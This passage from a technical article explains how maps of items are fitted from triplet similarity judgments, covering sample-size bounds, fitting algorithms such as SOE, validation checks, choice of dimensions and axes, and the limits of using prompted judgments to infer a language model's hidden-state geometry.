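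They prove that this takes on the order of dn log n comparisons, but guarantee accurate recovery only for ideal data, in which the items are dense and the rulers are at right angles. Real data can be far from ideal. With 1,000 random points in a 20-dimensional cube, the program detected fewer than five dimensions on average.

The comparisons it selects can also be given to an ordinary fitting program. Anderton and colleagues tested them against the same number of random comparisons. They scored the resulting maps on a scale where 1 means all distances from each item are ranked correctly and 0 means the ranking is no better than chance. For 500 points in a five-dimensional cube, about 39,000 selected comparisons scored 0.88, and random ones scored 0.61. For 1,000 images of handwritten digits, random comparisons scored 0.73, and selected ones scored only 0.01. The fitting program did not find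 the best possible map of the digits from either set, so the difference may be partly due to the program's search rather than the choice of comparisons.

### Landmarks

A landmark design ranks only a small set of ℓ chosen items, the landmarks, by their similarity to each item. Arias-Castro proves that the resulting map approaches the true arrangement as the number of items n grows, provided the landmarks gradually fill the region. With error-free answers, the design uses on the order of nℓ² + ℓ³ triplets. Since ℓ can grow as slowly as we like, the total can be nearly proportional to n. This does not violate the lower bound of order dn log n, because the map recovers the triplets that were not asked about only approximately.

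The number of dimensions is again the problem. In two dimensions, the earlier grid with a spacing of 0.2 needs only 25 landmarks. Ranking them by binary search takes at most about 116 questions per item, or 215,000 for 1,854 items. In ten dimensions, the same spacing needs almost ten million landmarks, and THINGS has far too few objects to fill the space.

Landmarks also save few questions when the goal is to settle every triplet. Jamieson and Nowak tested a version that also ranks all the other items by their similarity to each landmark. They added landmarks until the map satisfied every triplet, which took nearly as many questions as complete sorting.

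For noisy answers, the method in *Landmark Ordinal Embedding* (Ghosh, Chen and Yue, 2019) needs only d + 3 landmarks, because it assumes the logistic link and uses that link to recover distances from the frequencies of the answers. Ghosh and colleagues prove that order d⁸n log n answers are enough to keep the average error below a fixed limit. The factor d⁸ is 256 in two dimensions and 39 trillion in 50, though they believe a better analysis would reduce it considerably. In two-dimensional tests with 20,000 to 100,000 items, they used 200 n ln n answers, which is about 230 million for 100,000 items. They were mainly concerned with computing time, and they accept that their method needs more answers than slower methods do.

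### The constants in the prediction bound

Of these results, Jain and colleagues' comes closest to the case where someone sends a model random questions and receives noisy answers. Its constants are explicit, so we can check whether it gives a usable sample size.

The bound concerns the logistic loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that a map assigned to the answer the respondent actually gave. A map that assigns 50% to every answer has a loss of 0.69. The excess loss is the difference between the average loss of the fitted map and that of the true arrangement. With m random answers, it is at most about

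8γ √(18dn ln n / m),

where γ again limits the squared distance of any item from the centre. A second term allows for an unlucky sample, but it is negligible here.

Suppose γ is 1 and the analyst wants an excess loss of at most 0.1. Solving for m gives m = (8² × 18 / 0.1²) dn ln n = 115,200 dn ln n. For THINGS in 50 dimensions, dn ln n is about 0.7 million, so the theorem requires about 80 billion answers, or about 25 for each of the 3.18 billion triplets.

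The target, an excess loss of 0.1, is itself undemanding. A map has that excess loss on a question if it predicts 50% and the respondent answers one way 72% of the time. If the items lie in random directions at distance 1 from the centre of a 50-dimensional space, the answers to most questions are much closer to evenly split. A map that predicts 50% every time would then have an excess loss of only about 0.02, without using any data.

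The theorem can help scale up the number of answers from a pilot study, but it can't set that number from scratch. Suppose a pilot with 128 items and 35,000 answers produced a good map. For 1,854 items with the same number of dimensions, dn ln n is 22 times as large, which suggests about 790,000 answers. The number of possible triplets is about 3,100 times as large. This extrapolation assumes that the number of answers needed grows in proportion to the bound, and Jain and colleagues only conjecture that the bound has the right order.

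### Five thousand words in 4,096 dimensions

The calculation is qualitatively different for a language model's hidden states. The table compares THINGS with the 5,000-noun vocabulary of Schiekiera and colleagues at 4,096 dimensions, which is within the range of their models.

| Calculation | 1,854 items, 50 dimensions | 5,000 items, 4,096 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| All anchored triplets | 3.18 billion | 62.5 billion |
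| Sorting for every anchor, at most | 37 million | 307 million |
| Minimum to settle every triplet, from counting cells | 1.2 million | 120 million |
| dn ln n | 0.7 million | 174 million |
| Proved bound for an excess loss of 0.1, with γ = 1 | 80 billion | 20 trillion |

With 4,096 dimensions, a new item can rank up to 4,097 others in any order, so geometry does not restrict the order of most of the vocabulary. Counting cells gives a minimum number of questions that is about 40% of what sorting takes without geometry, so even the best adaptive strategy could not cut the number by much more than half. For THINGS, by contrast, there is room for a reduction by a factor of about 30.

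The number of dimensions matters much less if the analyst ignores near-ties. Arvanitakis, Chatziafratis and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal VC Dimension of Contrastive Learning with Margin*, consider only triplets in which the larger distance is more than 1 + α times the smaller. For α below 1, they prove that on the order of n/α² random triplets of this kind are enough to predict new ones in any number of dimensions. For 5,000 words and a margin of 20%, n/α² is 125,000, whereas nd is about 20 million.

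The proof projects the items onto a random line. If one distance is 1 + α times another, the projection preserves their order with a probability of at least (2/π) arctan(1 + α), which is more than one half. For example, wolf is 1.84 times as far from dog as cat is, so cat stays closer to dog in at least 68% of random projections. This bound does not depend on the number of dimensions.

A well-separated set of triplets therefore always has a one-dimensional map that gets noticeably more than half of them right. But one-dimensional maps are not flexible enough to do this for a long list of random answers. Once the list is longer than order n/α², some patterns of answers have no well-separated map in any number of dimensions. This limit allows an analyst to predict new answers from old ones.

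Arvanitakis and colleagues tested the idea with synthetic points and with an image network's 512-dimensional hidden states. At a margin of 20%, the error on new triplets changed little whether they fitted 16, 64 or 256 dimensions. These results only partly support the theorem, because each test kept the dimension of the original points fixed. The triplets used for fitting and testing also excluded comparisons closer than the margin.

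That exclusion could rule out most triplets of hidden states. In the earlier example of a layer with ten main directions and 3,000 minor ones, only one or two triplets in a hundred would meet a margin of 20%. A margin of 5% would include a little under half of the triplets, but n/α² would rise to 2 million. The best predictor may also be a rule that does not correspond to any single map, so the guarantee is of limited use to an auditor who wants to read distances from a map.

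### How studies of models chose their sample sizes

An analyst has to choose how many questions to ask only when the model must answer in text, because an analyst with access to the activations can compute the similarities directly.

Schiekiera and colleagues used enough trials for every noun to be a candidate for every cue at least once. Each trial involves choosing two words from 16, so they divided the other 4,999 nouns into groups of candidates for each cue. This takes 313 trials per cue, or about 1.57 million per model, and yields about 44 million triplets, or 0.07% of all possible triplets.

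Those triplets are not independent, because each choice of two words from 16 produces 28 of them. There are 120 possible choices, so each trial provides at most 6.9 bits, and all the trials together provide at most 11 million bits. Determining every triplet in 4,096 dimensions takes at least 120 million bits, so the trials could not do it even if the model never made a mistake, though they might be enough to predict most triplets.

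Studdiford and colleagues instead calculated the minimum number of answers as nd log₂ n, where n is the number of items and d the number of dimensions. They used 30 dimensions, which accounted for over 95% of the variance in a map of human judgments. For 128 items, the formula gives about 26,900 answers, and they collected more than that, 35,000 per model.

The formula gives the number of questions needed only up to a constant factor, and using it as a minimum assumes that this constant is 1. Replacing the base-2 logarithm with a natural one, as in the bound by Jain and colleagues, would lower the minimum to 18,600. Using that bound's proved constants, with the same γ and target as before, would raise it to about 2.1 billion. The figure of 30 dimensions comes from people's answers, and a model's answers might need more or fewer.

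Studdiford and colleagues also set aside 20% of the answers and monitored how well each map predicted them. This left 28,000 for fitting, just above their calculated minimum. The test on held-out answers is better evidence that a sample was large enough than the calculation, which depends on an unknown constant and on a number of dimensions taken from human data.

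## Fitting a map and testing it

A program searches for a map that agrees with as many of the collected answers as possible. This problem is NP-hard, so no known method can guarantee the best map in a reasonable time for every set of answers. Most programs start from a random map and improve it in small steps.

### One algorithm, step by step

Soft ordinal embedding (SOE), which Terada and von Luxburg published in 2014, is a good example. The analyst chooses the number of dimensions, and the program gives every item a random position. For each answer "A is closer to B than to C", it then calculates a loss:

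max(0, 1 + d(A, B) − d(A, C)).

The loss is zero only if C is at least one unit further from A than B is. Without this margin, a map with all the items at the same point would have zero loss.

Next, the program works out which small movements would reduce the total loss fastest. Suppose the only answer is that dog is closer to wolf than to cat, and the random start puts the three words on a line at 0, 2 and 1. The loss falls fastest if wolf moves towards dog and cat moves away at the same rate. Moving dog would change both distances equally, so dog stays where it is. With steps of 0.4, the program needs three of them:

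| Step | Dog | Wolf | Cat | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 0 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.8 | 2.2 | 0 |

With many answers, each item moves in the direction that the combined losses favour. The program stops when further steps hardly reduce the total.

The program may stop too early. Suppose other answers hold dog at 0 and wolf at 1. The respondent also said that dog and wolf are closer to each other than either is to cat, and that cat is closer to wolf than to dog. With cat at 3, the loss from these three answers is zero. If cat starts at −2, the loss is 2, and cat would have to pass through 0, where the loss is 5, to reach 3. A program that only takes steps reducing the loss will leave cat at −2. The usual remedy is to run the program from several random starts and keep the map with the lowest loss. Extra dimensions can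 also help. In a plane, cat could go around the other two words, and the loss would fall all the way.

### How the alternatives differ

STE and t-STE also move the items directly, but they do so to maximize the probability of the observed answers under their link functions. A version of the crowd kernel method does the same.

Another group of methods first estimates the table of inner products between all pairs of items, then calculates the positions from it. For 10,000 items, the table has 100 million entries, whereas a 50-dimensional map has 500,000 coordinates. One of these methods, generalized non-metric multidimensional scaling (GNMDS), uses a convex loss, which has no local optima where the program could get stuck. Vankadara and colleagues also tested two landmark methods and a new neural network that takes an arbitrary code for each item and outputs that item's position.

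### Which methods recover known maps

Vankadara and colleagues compared ten methods in about 500 experiments on 15 datasets. Earlier evaluations had compared at most three methods. Each dataset consisted of points with known positions, such as images of handwritten digits, so the researchers could compute triplets from the true distances and check each map against the original positions. They measured the error on 10,000 new triplets, the mismatch with the true positions after the best alignment, how well the map preserved each item's neighbourhood, and the running time. They also inspected plots of the maps.

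SOE had the lowest error on new triplets in all six main tests, which had between 1,797 and 581,012 items. It was also the only method that satisfied nearly all the training triplets on every dataset. GNMDS was among the fastest methods and the least accurate, despite its convex loss. The neural network seemed to get stuck on one set of digits, and the landmark methods had no consistent advantage in speed or accuracy. Vankadara and colleagues conjecture that SOE's loss has no bad local optima when there are enough triplets.

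SOE lost its lead when moderate or high noise was added to the answers, and performed about as well as STE, t-STE and the version of the crowd kernel method that moves items directly. The choice among these four may therefore matter little when a model's answers often contradict each other.

The number of triplets mattered more. The mismatch with the true positions fell sharply as the number of random triplets rose from 0.5 to 1 times nd log n, where d is the number of dimensions in the map. With fewer than 0.5 nd log n triplets, no method did better than a random arrangement on most datasets, even though many maps satisfied almost all their training triplets. About twice nd log n triplets were enough for a good reconstruction.

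For the 1,854 THINGS objects (n) in 50 dimensions (d), 2dn log n is 1.4 million with natural logarithms and 2.0 million with base-2 logarithms. The 4.58 million public human judgments exceed both figures, but the rule comes from error-free triplets, and people's answers are noisy.

### Why a low error is not enough

An analyst who has only answers cannot compare the map with the truth and usually reports the held-out triplet error instead. Two very different maps can have the same error, as in this example of four words on a line:

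| Word | First map | Second map |
|---|---|---|
| safe | 0 | 0 |
| risky | 1 | 1 |
| harmful | 3 | 2.1 |
| lethal | 7 | 50 |

Both maps give the same answers to all 12 possible triplets, so no held-out set of triplets can distinguish them. In the first map, "lethal" is 2.3 times as far from "safe" as "harmful" is, and in the second it is 24 times as far.

A correct map can still have a high error. If a respondent gives the less common answer 30% of the time, even a perfect map will mispredict 30% of the answers, a limit on accuracy called the noise ceiling.

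Künstle (2024), in *Machine Learning for Psychophysical Scaling with Ordinal Comparisons*, simulated an observer comparing ten shades of grey. With enough answers, the fitted scale came close to the true one despite some noise, but the held-out error stayed high because the held-out answers were noisy too. The held-out error minus the training error was a much better guide to the fitted scale's accuracy. Across different amounts of data and noise, the average difference had a correlation of 0.97 with the average distance between the fitted and true scales.

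An error of 30% on held-out answers and 29% on training answers therefore suggests a stable map of a noisy respondent. If the held-out error is 30% but the training error is only 5%, the map has probably fitted the noise. But the simulations used the correct number of dimensions and answers generated from distances. In the example with four words, the gap between the two errors is zero for both maps, so it would not help choose between them.

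### Choosing the number of dimensions

Adding dimensions almost always reduces the training error, so a common approach is to fit maps in one, two, three and more dimensions and stop when the held-out error stops falling. Künstle adds a statistical test and accepts another dimension only if the improvement is larger than chance would explain. In his simulations, this procedure never chose too many dimensions, but it chose too few when the answers were noisy or scarce.

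The test sometimes gave surprising results on human data. In one experiment, eight people compared tilted surfaces that differed only in angle. The test chose one dimension for three of them, two for four of them, and three for the remaining person. Künstle suggests that some people may have combined several cues, such as the size and density of the dots on the surface. He also warns that no realistic experiment could distinguish 50 dimensions from 60, because it would have far too few items to fill either space.

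*LORE* (Anand, Helbling and colleagues, 2026) estimates the dimension and the map together. It starts with more dimensions than it should need, for example 15, and adds a penalty to a smoothed version of SOE's loss. The penalty depends on the map's singular values, which measure how far the items spread along each of its main directions. A map with 15 coordinates but only three nonzero singular values is three-dimensional.

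The penalty is proportional to the sum of the square roots of the singular values. As a singular value σ shrinks, this sum falls at a rate of 0.5/√σ, which is 0.05 when σ is 100 and 5 when σ is 0.01. The penalty therefore hardly affects the main directions but pushes weak ones to zero. In each round, the program takes a step that reduces the triplet loss, shrinks each singular value at its own rate and removes any that reach zero. Anand and colleagues prove that this process converges, but not that it finds the best map or the true dimension.

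The researchers first tested LORE on 50 random points, using 10% of the possible triplets with some noise. It recovered the true dimension when that was no higher than about eight. They then took a language model's representations of 50 foods, each made up of 768 numbers, and reduced them to between one and ten dimensions. They gave LORE 2,940 noisy triplets computed from the reduced representations, and its estimates stayed close to the true dimension. This test resembles an attempt to recover hidden states, except that the researchers had first removed nearly all of the original dimensions.

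They then used human judgments, for which nobody knows the true dimension:

| Items compared | LORE: held-out accuracy | LORE: dimensions | SOE: held-out accuracy | SOE: dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 foods | 82.5% | 3.3 | 82.3% | 15 |
| 100 materials | 84.1% | 2.2 | 81.9% | 15 |
| 68 cars | 52.1% | 3.0 | 53.2% | 15 |
| 448 musicians | 75.6% | 27.8 | 81.4% | 30 |

LORE's dimension counts are averages over several runs. For foods, the two methods predicted new answers equally well, though one used 3.3 dimensions and the other 15. Anand and colleagues also ran Künstle's test on the foods, which gave 1.5 dimensions on average, with an accuracy of 78%. Three reasonable methods therefore produced very different dimension counts for foods.

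SOE uses every dimension it is given, so the figure of 15 is less informative than it looks. Anand and colleagues count all nonzero singular values, so a map can count as 15-dimensional even if nearly all its spread lies along three directions. LORE also failed to find a compact map of the musicians, a dataset with few answers per item. Neither method predicted the judgments of cars much better than guessing.

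### How certain is each point?

Some items may have a well-determined position, while others could move a long way without contradicting many answers. Lohaus, Hennig and von Luxburg (2019), in *Uncertainty Estimates for Ordinal Embeddings*, measure this uncertainty in two ways. In their bootstrap method, they fit 20 maps, each to a random 40% of the answers. They then rotate and rescale the maps to match one another and measure how much each item's position varies. Their Bayesian method draws 500 maps from those that are plausible given the answers.

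The variation also shows how reliable a predicted answer is. Suppose the distance from dog to wolf averages 4 across the maps and the distance from dog to cat averages 5, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. Lohaus and colleagues divide the difference of 1 by the sum of the standard deviations, also 1. They then use the normal distribution to convert this ratio into an 84% probability that wolf is closer to dog.

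In simulations, the estimated uncertainty rose with more noise and fell with more answers, as the true error did. The paper calls the estimates well calibrated on this basis, but it does not check whether predictions with a probability of 84% were right 84% of the time. It also notes that the estimates cannot reveal an error in the model itself, such as an unsuitable noise model, because every map would share it.

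Aligning the maps also distorts estimates of uncertainty. Fixing two items at 0 and 1 gives those items no uncertainty and exaggerates the uncertainty of the rest. Aligning all the items as closely as possible hides real differences in uncertainty between them. Künstle simulated greys whose noise increased with lightness, but after this alignment, the error bars were all about the same length. Ratios of distances avoid the problem because alignment doesn't change them.

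His own solution is to start with one fitted map and try small movements of its points, favouring those that still agree with the answers. This produces error bars without an alignment step. But the method assumes each item is already roughly in the right place, so it cannot show that an item belongs in a different part of the map.

### Checks that need no map

The simplest check is to repeat some questions. If every question is equally hard and two answers to the same question agree 82% of the time, the respondent gives the more common answer 90% of the time (0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82), so the noise ceiling is 90%. If difficulty varies, the true ceiling is lower than this calculation gives. For example, a respondent who is certain on half the questions and guesses on the other half agrees with itself 75% of the time. The calculation gives a ceiling of 85%, but the true ceiling is 75%.

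In *Ordinal Characterization of Similarity Judgments*, Victor, Aguilar and Waraich (2023) use repeated answers to the same questions to test what kind of dissimilarity could have produced them. They assume only that the more frequent answer to a question identifies the closer item, whatever the link function.

Their first test is for symmetry, meaning that dog is as far from wolf as wolf is from dog. Answers about three items fail if they form a cycle, in which each distance would have to be shorter than itself. Two of the eight possible patterns of answers form such a cycle, so random answers pass three-quarters of the time. Larger sets of items can contain longer cycles that this test misses.

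The second test is for an ultrametric dissimilarity, which describes a strict hierarchy such as a family tree of species. The distance between two items depends on how far up the tree their first common ancestor is. Dog and wolf are therefore equally far from oak, and in any group of three items, the two largest distances are equal. A respondent with such a dissimilarity would be equally likely to say that oak is closer to dog or to wolf. No finite number of answers can prove that the odds are exactly even, so the test measures how strongly the answers support even odds.

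The third test checks whether the answers fit a tree, where the distance between two items is the length of the path between them along the branches, and the branches can have any length. Items on a line also fit a tree, so answers that clearly fail the test rule out a one-dimensional map too. The corners of a square fail because both diagonals are longer than any side, and four items on a tree can't have two separate pairs that are both further apart than all the other pairs.

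Victor and colleagues applied the tests to judgments of textures, faces and the brightness of discs. Nearly all the answers were compatible with symmetry. Judgments of the faces as a whole didn't fit a strict hierarchy, but judgments of faces within one age group came closer to fitting one than random answers would. Judgments of discs with the same surround fitted a one-dimensional scale, but when the surrounds differed, the result depended on the participant.

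As few as two answers per question can be useful, but detecting subtle departures may take eight or more. For 25 items, getting eight answers to every triplet question requires 55,200 answers. The tests therefore suit a small selection of items better than a whole vocabulary. They are also fairly weak. In simulations, the tree test didn't reject a tree structure for points on two lines that met at a right angle, although these points lay in a plane.

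### Tversky's objections

The psychologist Amos Tversky argued that human similarity judgments often don't behave like distances. In *Features of Similarity* (1977), he reported that people judged North Korea to be more similar to China than China was to North Korea. He explained this with a model in which similarity increases with the features two items share and decreases with the features only one has. The two sets of unshared features can have different weights, so the direction of the comparison matters.

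Triplets can hide this kind of asymmetry. Suppose North Korea and China are 5 units apart, but a prominent country seems 2 units closer whenever it is the candidate. The distance is then 3 when North Korea is the anchor and 5 when China is. If we also subtract 2 units whenever the prominent country is the anchor, both distances are 3. This changes no answers, because it brings both candidates closer by the same amount. A symmetric dissimilarity therefore fits the answers just as well. The same is true of Tversky's model if the weights of the features are additive. Passing the symmetry test does not show that a respondent's similarity is symmetric.

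Tversky also found that the available options affect the judgment. When people were asked which of Sweden, Poland and Hungary was most similar to Austria, they most often chose Sweden. When Norway replaced Poland, most people chose Hungary. No fixed set of distances can explain both results. People may have grouped the countries by political system when the list included Poland and Hungary, and by region when it included Sweden and Norway.

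An analyst can test for this by asking about the same two candidates alongside different alternatives. The test is especially important for odd-one-out judgments and for tasks like the one used by Schiekiera and colleagues, which involves choosing two words from 16, because the other items may change which features matter.

### What to expect from a published map

A reader should look for the following checks:

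- The number of answers, compared with nd log n, and the base of the logarithm. Below about half this number, even error-free answers may produce a map no better than a random one.
- The held-out error, the training error and the noise ceiling. All the triplets from one answer should be on the same side of the split, and so should repeats of a question. Otherwise, the test partly measures how well the map remembers its training data.
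- Maps from several random starts, and from two separate halves of the answers. If the halves produce different distances, the data do not support claims about those distances.
- Results for a range of dimensions, especially for any conclusion that depends on the number chosen.
- A recovery test. The analyst treats the fitted map as the truth, simulates the same number of answers with the same noise, and fits a new map. If the new map differs greatly from the first, the original answers were probably too few or too noisy as well.
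- Error bars for the distances or ratios behind the main claims, with an explanation of how the analyst aligned the maps.
- Tests for cycles and for the influence of other options, on at least a sample of the items. If the answers fail these tests, more data will not make a single map of fixed distances correct.

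## From a correct map to the network's internal features

Suppose a map passes every check, so that it predicts new answers up to the noise ceiling and separate halves of the data produce the same distances. The map then shows how items are arranged on the scale behind the model's answers, up to a similarity transformation. But an auditor usually wants to know which features the network has or how its hidden states are arranged, and even a perfect map is not enough to determine either.

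### Triplets do not pick out axes

Suppose a network stores an animal's size in one number and its danger in another. Rotating the map by 45° gives each animal two new numbers:

| Animal | Size | Danger | First axis after rotation | Second axis after rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hamster | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| wasp | 0 | 1 | −0.71 | 0.71 |
| cow | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| bear | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.41 |

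After the rotation, the first axis is proportional to size minus danger and the second to size plus danger. Rotation doesn't change the answer to any triplet, so we cannot tell from the answers which pair of numbers the network stores. *Similarity-based representation factorization for revealing interpretable dimensions in representational data* (Mahner, Lam and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example. If a dog is more similar to a cow than to a car, the reason could be that the dog and cow are both animate, or both natural, or alike in size or shape.

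An analyst can still use a map to test for a property chosen in advance. If people's ratings of danger increase steadily in some direction across the map, linear regression will find that direction. Mahner and colleagues did something similar with a map of words built from free associations. It predicted people's ratings of nine properties, with correlations from 0.59 for familiarity to 0.84 for valence (how pleasant a word is). But ordinary regression would work equally well after any rotation of the map, so such a result is evidence for the map but not for its particular axes.

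### How SPoSE chooses its axes

Some methods do produce axes that people can name. The best known is SPoSE (sparse positive similarity embedding), which Zheng, Baker and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior*. They fitted it to 1.45 million odd-one-out judgments about the THINGS objects. SPoSE gives each object a list of numbers and uses the softmax model for the probability of each choice, with the inner products of these lists as the similarities.

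None of this determines the axes, because rotation leaves inner products unchanged. SPoSE adds two constraints that do depend on the axes. No number may be negative, and a penalty proportional to the sum of all the numbers pushes most of them towards zero.

Suppose "lemon" and "tennis ball" both have lists of length 1, with an inner product of 0.5. In two dimensions, the two lists are 60° apart, so there is room to rotate them by 30° without making any number negative:

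| Rotation | Lemon | Tennis ball | Sum of the numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.87) | 2.37 |
| 15° | (0.97, 0.26) | (0.26, 0.97) | 2.45 |
| 30° | (0.87, 0.5) | (0, 1) | 2.37 |

The penalty rules out the middle row but is the same for the other two. In the first row, lemon has only one feature and tennis ball is a mixture, and in the last row they are swapped. With many objects, exact ties like this are unlikely, but the program can still reach different solutions from different random starts.

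In practice the solutions are fairly stable. Zheng and colleagues started with 90 dimensions and kept the 49 that did not shrink to almost nothing. They then ran the program 11 more times and got 47 to 50 dimensions each time. Between any two runs, about 39 dimensions matched with a correlation of at least 0.8. The 49-dimensional version predicted 63.7% of new choices, close to the noise ceiling of about 67.3%.

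Stability across runs shows that the judgments and the constraints together determine most of the axes, but not that the constraints are true of the respondent. *VICE* describes SPoSE's penalty as a prior, which here means assuming, before seeing any data, that each number is probably small. Zheng and colleagues give a reason for assuming this about people, who describe an object by the features it has and seldom list those it lacks. An analyst who applies SPoSE to a language model's answers needs a separate reason to think the model's features are sparse and non-negative.

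Changing the method can change the axes a lot. Mahner and colleagues keep the rule against negative numbers but drop the sparsity penalty, and they fit a table of how often people kept each pair of objects together. On the same THINGS data, their method used 35 dimensions and SPoSE used 66, yet the two were almost equally accurate, at 64.0% and 64.1%. We therefore can't use accuracy to determine whether people have 35 features or 66. Mahner and colleagues also warn that if a program has too many dimensions, the extra ones may look meaningful even though they only fit noise.

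### Dimensions that many vision models share

Axes would be harder to dismiss as products of the method if very different networks produced the same ones. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* looked for such agreement in its 162 models. For each model, it used the hidden states just before the output, rather than triplets, to calculate the similarities between 22,248 images. It then split each model's similarities into 50 non-negative dimensions, for a total of 8,100.

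The study paired each dimension with a counterpart in every other model and measured how closely the two matched in which images scored highly. The average agreement, corrected for chance, is the dimension's universality score. Scores ranged from almost 0 to 0.54, while agreement between repeated runs on a single model was typically 0.84. Random noise and untrained networks scored close to zero, so non-negativity alone does not produce the agreement.

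People then looked at the top images for 1,059 representative dimensions. They found no clear theme in 78% of the least universal dimensions, compared with 4% of the most universal ones. Most of the universal dimensions grouped images by what they showed, such as animals or food. No single difference in architecture, training task or training data explained which models had more universal dimensions. The more universal half of each model's dimensions correctly predicted 42% of people's odd-one-out choices, compared with 37% for the other half and 33% for guessing.

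This is good evidence that some axes reflect something the models share, but weaker evidence about how any one model works. Universal dimensions contributed no more to a model's similarities than other dimensions, so an analyst who reports only the dimensions people can name leaves out much of the geometry. The method also cannot recover features in superposition, where a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. And the study did not alter any dimension to see whether the model's output changed, so it does not show that the models use these dimensions separately.

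### Directions that the answers ignore

The scale behind a model's answers may give some parts of the hidden state more weight than others. In a simple version of this, the model compares items x and y by the length of W(x − y), where W is a matrix. Since W(x − y) = Wx − Wy, a perfect map then shows the points Wx rather than the hidden states x, and it leaves out any direction that W multiplies by zero.

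Suppose the hidden states for three occupations have three numbers, and the third tracks how strongly the training text associates the job with women. When someone asks which jobs are alike, the model uses the first two numbers and ignores the third:

| | Hidden state | Point on the map |
|---|---|---|
| nurse | (1, 3, 4) | (1, 3) |
| surgeon | (2, 3, 0) | (2, 3) |
| librarian | (3, 1, 4) | (3, 1) |

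In the hidden states, nurse is closer to librarian (2.83) than to surgeon (4.12). On the map, nurse is still 2.83 from librarian but only 1 from surgeon, so surgeon is closer. The third number in a job's hidden state could take any value without changing any answer. If the model uses that number when it screens applications, even a perfect map of these answers would not reveal this.

Different wording, such as asking who usually does each job, could make the model use the third number, which amounts to a different W. An auditor can therefore reveal more directions by wording the question in several ways, but any direction the model doesn't use under any tested wording will stay hidden.

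The same limit appears in research on preferences. *Simultaneous Preference and Metric Learning from Paired Comparisons* (2020) estimates a person's ideal item along with the metric they use to compare items. If the metric ignores a direction, comparisons cannot show where the ideal item lies along it. According to the paper, this matters little for predicting the person's preferences, because that position hardly affects them. But it may matter to an auditor who uses similarity questions to learn about a different task.

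### Learning the weights when hidden states are known

An analyst who has only the answers cannot separate W from the hidden states. If W doubles the first coordinate, the map is the same as if that coordinate were already twice as large and W left it unchanged. With an open-weight model, the analyst knows the hidden states x and can try to estimate W from the triplets, which is called metric learning.

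Jain, Mason and Nowak (2017), in *Learning Low-Dimensional Metrics*, write the squared distance as

(x − y)ᵀ K (x − y), where K = WᵀW.

In the example with occupations, K has 1, 1 and 0 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so an analyst who recovered K would see that the model ignores the third number. For hidden states of 4,096 numbers, K has about 8.4 million separate entries, but if the answers depend on only ten directions, about 41,000 numbers can describe it. Jain and colleagues prove that the number of triplets needed grows roughly in proportion to this smaller figure when the items are spread evenly in all directions.

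They also prove that the estimate of K approaches the true K when the link function is known and the items vary in every direction of the hidden state, which requires more items than the hidden state has coordinates. Less intuitively, knowing that only a few of the original coordinates matter does not, in the worst case, make K any easier to learn than knowing only that it has few directions. *Metric Learning in an RKHS* (2025) extends guarantees of this kind to metrics that first apply a nonlinear transformation to the items, though its guarantees are about predicting new triplets.

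Attarian, Roads and Mozer (2020) used the same idea to connect a network with people in *Transforming Neural Network Visual Representations to Predict Human Judgments of Similarity*. They had 112,784 human triplet judgments about photographs of birds and an image classifier whose last hidden layer has 4,096 numbers. Inner products between the original hidden states predicted 67.8% of the human choices. An earlier method that only rescaled each coordinate predicted 78.0%, and a full matrix of learned weights predicted 90.3%.

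The hidden states therefore contained far more of the information behind people's choices than their original geometry suggested. But this doesn't mean that the classifier weighs its coordinates as people do, because the researchers learned the weights from human answers. The full matrix also had almost 17 million entries, fitted to about 90,000 triplets at a time, so many other matrices might have predicted the choices equally well. Accuracy was lower when the test used new photographs than when it used new triplets of photographs from the fitting. If an analyst fitted W to a language model's own answers, a good fit would also show only that some weighting of the hidden states predicts the answers, and the model might still produce them in another way.

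### Identical outputs from different hidden distances

Attarian and colleagues also note that the coordinates of a classifier's last hidden layer are arbitrary, because the output layer can undo any invertible (reversible) linear transformation of them. This gives a simple counterexample to the idea that a model's answers reveal its hidden distances.

A language model calculates its logits by multiplying the final hidden state h by an output weight matrix U. If we replace every h with Ah, where A is invertible, and U with UA⁻¹, the new logits are UA⁻¹Ah = Uh, the same as before.

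Suppose three inputs have final hidden states a = (0, 0), b = (1, 0) and c = (0, 2), and let A be diag(4, 1), which multiplies the first number by 4 and leaves the second unchanged. The model has only two tokens, with output weights (2, 1) and (0, 3). We compensate by dividing each token's first weight by 4, which gives (0.5, 1) and (0, 3).

| Input | Original hidden state | Original logits | New hidden state | New logits |
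|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | (0, 0) | 0 and 0 | (0, 0) | 0 and 0 |
| b | (1, 0) | 2 and 0 | (4, 0) | 2 and 0 |
| c | (0, 2) | 2 and 6 | (0, 2) | 2 and 6 |

Before the change, a is at distance 1 from b and 2 from c, so b is its nearest neighbour. After the change, a is at distance 4 from b and still 2 from c, so c is its nearest neighbour. The original and changed networks give the same probabilities for every prompt, including every triplet question, so their answers lead to the same map, which cannot match both sets of hidden distances.

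Prompted triplets therefore cannot identify the distances between hidden states without further assumptions. Asking more questions or measuring exact probabilities would not help, because both versions of the model give the same answers with the same probabilities. They would also give the same numerical similarity ratings, so the problem is not specific to ordinal judgments.

The change is easy to make in many real language models. Their last step before the output weights multiplies each coordinate by a learned number, so the change only requires multiplying one of those numbers by 4 and dividing the matching output weights by 4. Models that reuse the output weights to read their input need a further adjustment. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) states the general rule that a language model's output probabilities stay the same under any invertible A.

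Cosine similarity has the same weakness. According to *Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings* (2019), the training objective of common word embeddings is invariant to any invertible linear transformation, but only rotations, reflections and uniform rescaling preserve cosine similarities. Two embeddings that fit the training objective equally well can therefore rank the same word pairs differently.

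Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, transformed the last hidden layer of a small image classifier and compensated in the output weights, so that every prediction stayed the same. When the transformation stretched one direction 20 times as much as another, 37% of the images got a new nearest neighbour by cosine similarity. In a network for handwritten digits, he compared each image's ten nearest neighbours before and after a transformation. The overlap, measured as shared images divided by all images in either set, averaged 0.72. At that overlap, the two sets share more than eight of their ten images, so Cain's reading that 28% of neighbours changed is too high. Both networks were small, and he transformed only one layer.

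### Which transformations are possible, and where

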